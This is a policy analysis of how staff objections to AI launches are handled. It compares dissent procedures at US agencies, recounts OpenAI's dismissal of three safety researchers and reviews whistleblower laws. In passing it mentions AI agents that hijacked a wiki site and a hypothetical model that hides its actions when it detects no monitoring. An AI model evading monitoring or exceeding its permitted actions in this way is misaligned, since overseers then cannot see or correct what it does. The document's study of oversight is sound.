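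The study is more useful for interpreting a low number of reports. Compliance officers told the researchers that many executive teams aimed for zero reports, which a company can achieve by not telling employees that the reporting system exists. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, conclude that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems. Directors of an AI company should therefore not take a low number as proof that the company has few problems.

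The comparison with AI releases is loose, though. People who report theft or harassment are alleging misconduct, whereas colleagues who disagree about a launch usually differ in judgement. Lawsuits also measure only the harm that ends up in court, not the delays to sound products caused by objections.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has procedures for disagreements about technical judgement. Suppose an NRC engineer thinks a plant's flood defences are too weak. If her colleagues' approval of them is still a draft, she can file a non-concurrence, a formal refusal to endorse it. Once the agency has adopted its position, she can file a differing professional opinion instead. A panel then examines her objection, a senior manager issues a written decision, and she can appeal to the head of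 the agency's staff.

The NRC built much of this procedure after complaints about an older version. In 2000, the NRC's inspector general found that cases could go on for years. A review panel then recommended an appeal, a 120-day limit, and one manager responsible for the programme across the agency (NRC, 2002). It also wanted staff to discuss a disagreement informally before filing, much as OpenAI prefers its employees to do.

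NRC staff rarely file differing professional opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, or two to three a year in an agency of several thousand people. The agency had issued decisions on 24 of them. There seems to be no public tally of how many decisions favoured the employee, so outsiders can't tell how often the procedure corrects a mistake. But an NRC engineer who files an opinion about flood defences can at least count on a decision, whereas OpenAI's Compliance team promises only to tell an employee when it has finished reviewing a safety concern.

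The evidence on retaliation is worrying but thin. Senator Edward Markey cited an internal survey in which NRC staff reported a backlash after dissenting, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). He also said that people from many NRC offices had told his staff about systematic retaliation. A spokesman replied that not all formal objections end badly, noting that the chief of the risk analysis division had filed one.

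The NRC later surveyed people who had filed differing professional opinions. All the responses from 2016 described exclusion from work activities and missed promotions, Utility Dive reported, but they may have come from just one person. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, worked out from the percentages that nine people had probably answered in 2013. In 2016, every answer scored either 0% or 100%, as it would with a single respondent.

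A broader survey found that 15% of NRC employees would be unwilling to use the procedure. The agency called this encouraging, but it would mean that several hundred people might keep a safety concern to themselves. In 2019, the NRC was still considering how staff should raise claims of retaliation, according to an NRC progress report. Improving the dissent procedures was again on the agenda at a June 2025 workshop of former commissioners, managers and staff, described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025).

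### Formal dissent at NASA

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing seven astronauts. During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, which foam had struck at launch, but managers did not pursue the request. The accident board recommended an independent engineering authority, according to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health who oversee projects independently of the managers running them.

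These officials also guide a dissent through the organisation. An engineer who has argued against a decision and lost can ask for a formal review. The people involved document the disagreement, and a higher-level manager decides. The engineer can appeal through successive levels up to NASA's administrator, according to the agency's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023).

NASA's training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, distinguish a formal dissent from milder reactions such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." A formal dissent needs a sound rationale and must be important enough to justify senior managers' time. These requirements keep minor disagreements away from the administrator, but they could discourage someone who has only an uneasy feeling, as OpenAI's testers did in April 2025.

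According to the slides, dissents have led to safety improvements in many cases. There seems to be no public count of dissents or reversals, so nobody can compare these successes with the failures.

An objection can reach the person in charge and still be overruled, as happened at NASA in 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might damage it, as it had Columbia. The administrator, Michael Griffin, launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials put their objection on record but accepted the launch for the same reason. The flight went well, which doesn't settle who was right, but Griffin made the decision knowing what his experts feared and with a plan to protect the crew.

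Staff do not always trust internal dissent procedures. Flying magazine reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees published what they called a formal dissent against rapid changes at the agency, and that some described a climate of fear. They objected to the agency's direction rather than a particular launch, so a procedure designed for engineering decisions may not have suited them.

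### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department has a firmer deadline for replying to dissent than the other two agencies, but its channel seems to have little effect on policy. From the beginning, diplomats asked that the department be required to respond. After it gave them a right to dissent in 1971, the head of an internal forum for alternative ideas objected that nobody had to act on their dissents. The department formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972 and put its policy planning staff in charge, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023).

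Any US citizen employed by the State Department can send a message about foreign policy through its Dissent Channel. The policy planning staff have two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017). The staff normally pass the message to the secretary of state, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for political affairs.

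Diplomats sent an average of almost nine dissent messages a year in the period covered by The Foreign Service Journal (2023), with a record 33 in 1977. The number fell to two in 2000, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, and diplomats agreed that his administration encouraged dissent. Under Ronald Reagan, many said they were afraid to use the dissent channel, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*. As with company hotlines, the number of objections seems to depend partly on how staff expect their leaders to react.

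Most dissent messages from US diplomats remain secret, and few of the public ones appear to have changed policy. Fifty-one diplomats opposed US policy on Syria in 2016, and nearly 1,000 reportedly opposed President Trump's travel ban in 2017, both without success. The Congressional Research Service found one apparent exception, a 1992 message on Bosnia that some people credit with helping to bring about the 1995 peace agreement. As with disputes at AI companies, the public cases may be unrepresentative.

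*The Foreign Service Journal* argues that strong dissents have influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Such delayed influence is valuable in foreign policy, where a war or an alliance can last for decades, but it would come too late for an engineer who thinks next month's launch is unsafe.

Under the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998), anyone who retaliates against dissenters is subject to disciplinary action. Such a rule offers limited protection when the people being criticised outrank those who enforce it. The Nixon administration reassigned Archer Blood, the consul general in East Pakistan, after he and 20 of his staff protested in 1971 about mass killings there. In 2017 the White House warned officials who disagreed with Trump to quit, according to a news report cited in POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020).

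| | Nuclear regulator | NASA | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | A written decision, with an appeal | A decision by higher management | A substantive reply in 30–60 working days |
| Highest level | Head of the agency's staff, in most cases | Administrator | Secretary of state |
| Use | 28 in about ten years | No public count found | Almost nine a year on average |
| Effect on decisions | No public tally found | Numerous changes, according to NASA | Rare among public cases |
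| Retaliation | Reported in very small surveys | Some staff described a climate of fear in 2025 | Banned, but Blood lost his post |

POGO, a US watchdog group, reviewed dissent channels at six agencies. Many employees called them a waste of time and feared reprisals, though some who had used them said they had not faced retaliation. POGO found few public successes. It also distinguishes channels that report a disagreement from those that must resolve it. The nuclear regulator and NASA have to decide whether an objection is right, while the State Department has to reply to it.

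In a dispute over an AI release, a duty to decide is more useful than a duty to reply. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reportedly got a reply, but no decision on whether the monitoring was adequate. Diplomats often disagree with the government's aims, which elected leaders are entitled to choose, whereas an engineer who says a safeguard doesn't work is making a claim that someone can test.

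### Disagreement inside the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer comparison because it decides whether companies may sell new drugs. After approving one, it must publish the scientific reviews behind the decision, including any disagreements in them.

MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval*, searched these documents for all 174 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. They found disagreement among reviewers or leaders in 42 cases (24%). In 12 of those cases (7% of all the drugs), the disagreement was about whether to approve the drug. More often it was about the terms, such as safety warnings, further studies or which patients should get the drug.

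When the FDA approved the 12 disputed drugs, it required further study or a plan to manage the risks for 11 of them. The objections may have led to those conditions, although the FDA might have imposed them anyway. The researchers studied only approved drugs, so they could not count cases in which a reviewer persuaded the agency to reject one. They may also have missed disagreements that nobody wrote down.

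Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, tracked later safety actions on the same drugs, such as added warnings or withdrawals. The FDA took action on 16 of the 42 drugs that reviewers had disagreed about (38%) and on 62% of the rest. At the higher rate, it would have acted on about 26 of the 42.

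Eadie and colleagues suggest that disagreement prompted the FDA to address risks before approval. Of the disputed drugs, 48% had a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, from the start, compared with 31% of the others. The study is some of the best evidence that internal dissent can improve a release decision, because it links written objections to later outcomes across a whole set of approvals, including those that never became scandals.

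The link may still not be causal. Reviewers might argue most about drugs with obvious risks, which would get strong warnings whether or not anyone objected. A drug that already has the strongest warning also has less room for a new one. The study also did not measure whether the early warnings kept useful drugs from patients, which would make fewer later warnings a poor result.

### When outside experts vote no

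The FDA also asks committees of outside experts to vote on some drugs. The votes are only advisory, and the committees normally meet in public. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the agency's actions matched 88% of 298 votes from 2010 to 2021. The experts may have persuaded the FDA, or they may have predicted what it was going to do anyway. The agency may also have organised the meetings in a way that favoured the answer it wanted.

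An FDA advisory committee's vote against a new drug usually delayed its approval. A year after a vote against, 88% of drugs were still unapproved. But by late 2022, the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 drugs that committees had voted against, excluding cases where a second vote had replaced the first. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against. Manufacturers could gather new evidence in that time, which means many of these approvals didn't contradict the committee's advice. However, the FDA usually didn't ask the committee to review the new evidence.

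An earlier study seems to contradict this picture because it followed each decision for only a year. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committees' advice 22% of the time and was usually stricter than they were, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. With more time, the agency approved both drugs the committees had supported and drugs they had opposed, so it looked stricter at first and more lenient later.

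Outside opposition to approval appears more common than internal opposition. In Daval and colleagues' data, committees had voted against 20 of the 162 new drugs (12%) that the FDA approved after a vote. In the internal study, FDA staff had disagreed over approving 7% of the new drugs. The figures are not directly comparable, because the agency can choose which drugs to send to a committee and may choose the difficult ones.

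### Aduhelm and the limits of advice

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although the agency's advisory committee had opposed the drug almost unanimously. FDA statisticians also thought the evidence was too weak. The two warnings weren't fully independent, because the committee had seen a critical statistical review before it voted.

The FDA approved the drug through a faster route, which allows a drug onto the market because it affects a sign of the disease, before its maker has confirmed that patients benefit. Several committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, said the approval might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made that I can remember", according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. He later helped write Daval and colleagues'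 study.

Biogen gave up Aduhelm in 2024, after Medicare restricted coverage and few patients took it. The company said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness, so the drug's commercial failure doesn't prove that the FDA was wrong to approve it. The procedure let outsiders see that the agency had overruled its advisers and examine its reasons. OpenAI's council on wellbeing also opposed a product unanimously, but the public learned about its advice from a newspaper.

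Leaders can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. The share of newly approved drugs that the FDA had sent to an advisory committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The agency may have had good reasons, such as the time it takes to prepare a meeting, but a committee's right to advise is of little use if the agency can decide not to consult it.

FDA staff sometimes object to holds as well. In early 2026 Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre that oversees vaccines, refused to accept Moderna's application for a flu vaccine even though his staff considered it ready for review. The agency soon reversed his decision after its commissioner spoke to Trump, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reported that Prasad left in April while under investigation for his conduct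 at work, and that he faced accusations of retaliating against staff who questioned him. Because his superiors overruled him, the case is poor evidence that staff can correct a wrong hold themselves.

### What AI companies share with these bodies

As at these agencies, experts at AI companies disagree about uncertain evidence, leaders can overrule them, and delay can be harmful. NASA is the most like an AI company of the four agencies because it builds what it launches. AI companies have an advantage over the FDA because they can release a model to a few users first and can withdraw a model they host within hours. Release conditions like those FDA reviewers argue about are therefore often practical for AI too.

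The biggest difference is that an FDA reviewer doesn't work for the company that wants to sell the drug, so her employer loses no sales when she recommends against approval. An AI safety researcher who opposes a launch is like a scientist at the drug company, but with no regulator to make the final decision.

The FDA must also base its decisions on a record. The law requires manufacturers to provide evidence that a drug is safe and effective, and a company whose drug is rejected can ask a court to review the agency's reasons. Researchers were later able to study 174 approvals because the agency had to publish its reviews. No law requires Anthropic to publish its staff's comments on a Risk Report or to answer them.

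Written reasons also have limits. According to RAPS's *Review Highlights Lack of Consistency*, researchers who studied borderline drug approvals found that the FDA never cited its reasoning in earlier cases. The agency gave each decision its own rationale, which made it hard to tell whether the same argument would work for another drug. An AI company could likewise document every launch carefully but apply a different standard each time.

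Legal responsibility can make officials more careful about what they approve. In January 2026 AP reported that two senior FDA officials had declined to sign approvals under a new fast-track programme, at least one of them after looking into its legality. An official who signs vouches that the drug meets the agency's standards and may face an investigation or a lawsuit if the drug later causes harm. But the refusals didn't stop the programme, because the agency gave the job of signing to its deputy chief medical officer.

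## What do employees risk by objecting, and what protects them?

Employees who object can lose their jobs, their shares and their standing in a small industry, and the laws that protect them have large gaps. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three say they had warned inside the company that new designs could make its models harder to monitor. Korbak and Balesni had also worked closely with outside safety researchers. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information, but they believe it was for pressing the company on safety.

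### How OpenAI came to dismiss the researchers

The disagreement was partly about whether people will still be able to read models' written reasoning. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

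Balesni and some colleagues wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build such models. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. The proposal resembled an earlier one by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

Korbak was in touch with Greenblatt because Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. They communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he had also complained internally that METR would not get enough access. According to KJZZ, Wang, the third researcher, coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch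 up. AI company staff used the term in their open letter that July.

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, the company called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

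The researchers describe different explanations from OpenAI and say none was in writing. Korbak, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but would not say what he had done wrong. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he understood as an accusation of leaking.

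Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access for recruiting work, and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive straight away. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell which rule Wang broke.

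On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

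OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and didn't want to argue over individual cases in public. The company also told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested a reply by 13 November, but OpenAI does not seem to have published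 one.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded evaluators.

### What outsiders can't settle

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source. Neither side can use the disappearing messages to show whether the researchers leaked anything.

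It is also unclear what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear but hasn't published the ones it says the researchers broke. The researchers say they followed the company's norms while it was still working out its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They protect against hackers, but they also stop an employer from checking what its staff have sent.

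The company's motive is even harder to establish. Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. All three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the pace of AI development, and Korbak had posted that he was happy to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does. This favours OpenAI, because a company that wanted to silence critics could have acted earlier. But a company might tolerate critical posts and still punish people who help outsiders check its work.

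An employee can also break a rule and still be dismissed for speaking out. If many OpenAI employees use Signal for work and the company dismissed only outspoken ones, the rule may have been a pretext. To find out, someone would have to compare these cases with how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same things, and only the company has those records.

The dismissals can discourage other staff, whatever the true reason for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but the fear would be reasonable, because even an employee who believes OpenAI's account doesn't know what to avoid. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations is weak evidence of sincerity, because the company would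 have said it agreed regardless. He thinks clear rules on working with outsiders would be an early test of whether it meant it. OpenAI's restriction on staff contact with Apollo's evaluators clarifies one of those rules but doesn't make it any easier to talk in private.

### Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Both had worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company was punishing him for warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his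 dismissal. As with the executive who opposed adult mode, the timing doesn't show whether OpenAI dismissed him for objecting.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it, and those who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million.

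After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested equity and released most former employees from the agreement. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but people may have kept quiet because they believed the company could.

Even a small chance of losing that much can keep someone quiet. If an employee has $2 million at stake and thinks she has a 5% chance of losing it all by speaking out, her expected loss is $100,000. If her warning prevents a disaster, almost all the benefit goes to other people. Current staff may also lose their salary and future shares, and a foreign researcher who depends on a work visa may have to leave the country.

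In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no loss of vested equity for making it;
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
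- a culture in which staff can criticise openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who share confidential information about risks with the public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, and California passed a law that partly adopted two of the letter's ideas: an anonymous internal channel and protection for people who report dangers that may not be illegal. Legislators and companies had other reasons to act, including the publicity about OpenAI's exit agreements, so it is hard to say how much the letter itself achieved. The letter also proposed a protected way to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation, but this has not become law.

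### Dangers that break no law

The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. California's general whistleblower law, for example, protects an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of a law or regulation. An employee who reports that a company tested a model badly before release may have no protection if no law sets a standard for that testing.

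California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows this gap for frontier developers. European whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Congress, would go further than either in some respects.

| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
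| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a specific danger, or a security vulnerability |
| Whom they can tell | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | Federal officials, Congress, or someone in the company with authority over them or the problem |

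SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of model behaviour, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. An employee who thinks a chatbot encourages suicidal teenagers would have to rely on other laws for protection.

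SB 53 also protects few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers, for instance. Under the final law, an engineer who discovers a serious danger may have no protection if managing such risks isn't her job.

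But SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, and forbids it to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. An employee who reports that her company skipped a test its framework requires is therefore reporting a violation of state law, whether or not skipping the test made the model dangerous. She has reason to read the framework closely before she complains, although the same rule gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

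The law requires large developers to run an internal channel where covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The developer must give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This ensures that directors find out about a concern even if executives would prefer to withhold it. But the law doesn't require a company to wait for a quarterly update before launching a model.

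A covered employee who sues for retaliation must show that her protected report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees because the employer usually holds most of the evidence about its motives.

### Would SB 53 protect the three researchers?

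Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who explains that California law protects disclosures made to the government or within the company, but not those made to private groups or the press. Nolan concludes that the researchers probably don't legally qualify as whistleblowers. That seems right if OpenAI dismissed them for sharing information with an outside safety group.

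However, they also raised concerns internally, and Korbak believes this was the real reason he was dismissed. SB 53 may have protected those warnings if he was a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe that less readable models posed a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI would have to present strong evidence about the breach of trust, which it has so far declined to describe. But a general worry about where AI design is heading might not be specific enough. None of the three is publicly known to have sued.

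### Protection in Europe and the bill in Congress

European law covers more people and may also cover more dangers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A release could therefore breach the Act if the developer did too little about a serious danger, even one that no rule names. An employee is protected even if her report turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe it was true.

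Under EU whistleblower rules, an employee can report to her company or go directly to the authorities, including the EU's AI Office, which opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to think there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If she is then punished, her employer must prove it had other reasons. These rights work through the laws of the member states, so a researcher employed in San Francisco may find them hard to use.

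The US bill is the only one of the three that would protect people nationwide for reporting a danger without requiring them to show that it could kill dozens of people. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill's definition of a violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. It also covers security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. The bill offers no financial rewards for reporting.

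Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but the bill remained pending. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the House version, H.R. 3460, had been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. A larger package introduced in April, which includes support for AI whistleblowers, had not received a markup either.

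If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The House bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, is a Republican, but one of its co-sponsors, Ted Lieu, will be part of the House Democratic leadership.

### Asking an outsider for a second opinion

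A hypothetical researcher in California tests models for severe risks. A new model has passed every test that the law and the company's framework require, so the launch is lawful. But in her own experiments, the model sometimes hides its actions when it seems not to detect any monitoring. She has run only 40 trials and may have misread the results. Before she tries to stop the launch, she wants to show the transcripts to an evaluator at METR who has studied similar behaviour in other companies' models.

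SB 53 probably covers her job, but it wouldn't protect her for talking to METR. Because METR is a private organisation, the company could dismiss her for showing it confidential transcripts, even if her fears turned out to be justified. She could safely tell a manager or the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial. But she wants to talk to the evaluator because she isn't sure whether she has reasonable cause, and the law does little to help her find out.

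She could use the company's anonymous channel, which under SB 53 requires only a good-faith belief. But if nobody else has run these experiments, her colleagues will guess who sent the report. She might also approach the government testers at CAISI, which has relevant experts and may count as a "federal authority". She would be taking a chance, because SB 53 doesn't define that term, and she would still need reasonable cause.

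If she worked in Paris, she could report to the AI Office if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to deal with a systemic risk. The proposed federal act would protect her if she were a contractor, or if the danger were too small for SB 53 to cover. But neither law would normally protect her for showing the transcripts to METR, because a private evaluator is not an authority or part of the company.

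The safest way to get a second opinion is to ask the company for permission first. If METR evaluators are already embedded there and she is approved to talk to them, doing so may be part of her ordinary job. Even then, approval may not protect her. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR and, by his account, still dismissed him over how he did it. She would want to know, preferably in writing, which documents she may show and which apps she may use. If the company refuses, she can't easily claim later that she didn't know the rule.

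She can also ask a lawyer whether a disclosure is protected, but a lawyer probably can't tell her whether her experiment is sound. AIWI's Third Opinion service helps AI staff consult independent experts without sharing confidential information. An expert could tell her whether 40 trials are enough to detect this kind of behaviour, but couldn't check transcripts that she isn't allowed to share.

None of these laws would delay the launch while she looks for help. If she reports through a protected route and the company dismisses her, a court might award her compensation or give her her job back, probably long after customers have started using the model.

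### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to stop staff from deciding for themselves which outsiders to trust. Rivals and foreign governments want the companies' designs, and a leak can't be undone. In the weeks before OpenAI dismissed the researchers, authorities arrested a man accused of bugging the company's sensitive meetings, according to The Free Press Journal. A well-meaning employee may also misjudge how secure an outside group is, or how much a rival could learn from a detail that seems harmless.

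Secrecy can also serve safety. If a company discovers a technique that makes models more capable but harder to monitor, a leak might lead its rivals to adopt it. After The Information's article, OpenAI's chief scientist raised a similar worry about an industry-wide race. Safety staff who fear such designs therefore have their own reason to keep the details secret.

Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations. This is reasonable because almost anyone could set up such an organisation, and some would be careless or have ties to a competitor. Legislators could partly address this objection by protecting only disclosures to approved evaluators. In September 2026, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which would make this easier (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

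The argument for confidentiality is weaker when secrecy keeps the public from learning about harm that has already happened. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site but did not disclose this until independent researchers did. The House Democrats complained that when OpenAI answered an earlier letter from them in August, it did not mention that two employees had warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. An employee could have revealed either fact without explaining how any model works.

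Disputes are hardest to resolve when the danger lies in something the company keeps secret. An employee who thinks a model's architecture makes the model impossible to monitor can't explain why without describing the architecture. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, but told its employees not to share model architectures with them because of the high risk of leaks. The precaution is understandable, but it prevents METR's evaluators from fully checking a warning like the one Korbak and Balesni gave at OpenAI.

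## Which rules make an objection count?

Protection from dismissal makes it safer to object, but executives can keep a critic in her job and still ignore her. Seven rules could make ignoring her harder. Nobody has compared AI launches with and without any of these rules, so the case for each depends on evidence from past disputes, experiments and other fields, and on some reasoning about how people would behave under it.

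### Objecting before the decision

An objection is most useful before the decision makers have committed to a launch plan. It can then still lead to another test, a stronger safeguard or a smaller launch without anyone having to admit a mistake. A company could ask each person who tested a model to write down whether they would launch it and why, before they hear what their colleagues or the chief executive think. Their answers would be more independent than comments in a meeting.

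This takes a few days, usually when the schedule is tightest and test results are still arriving. A company can also follow the rule without gaining anything from it. It might collect views on Monday and change the model on Thursday, or classify a launch as too minor for a round of comments. Anthropic collects comments on its periodic Risk Reports, so a launch between reports can go ahead without any. The rule works better if every major launch has its own round of comments and a significant change to the model reopens that round.

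Some problems turn up the night before a launch. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a hypothetical government project to build human-level AI should handle urgent warnings. One precedent is CRITIC, a system that US agencies set up in 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time this intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. An AI company could manage with a phone number that staff can call at any hour and a named person who can postpone the launch until morning.

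### Answering in writing

If executives have to answer an objection in writing, they have to explain what is wrong with it. A proper answer would say which facts the company accepts, which it disputes and why it is going ahead. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring were reportedly told that the tests had to stay on schedule, an answer that would not meet this standard.

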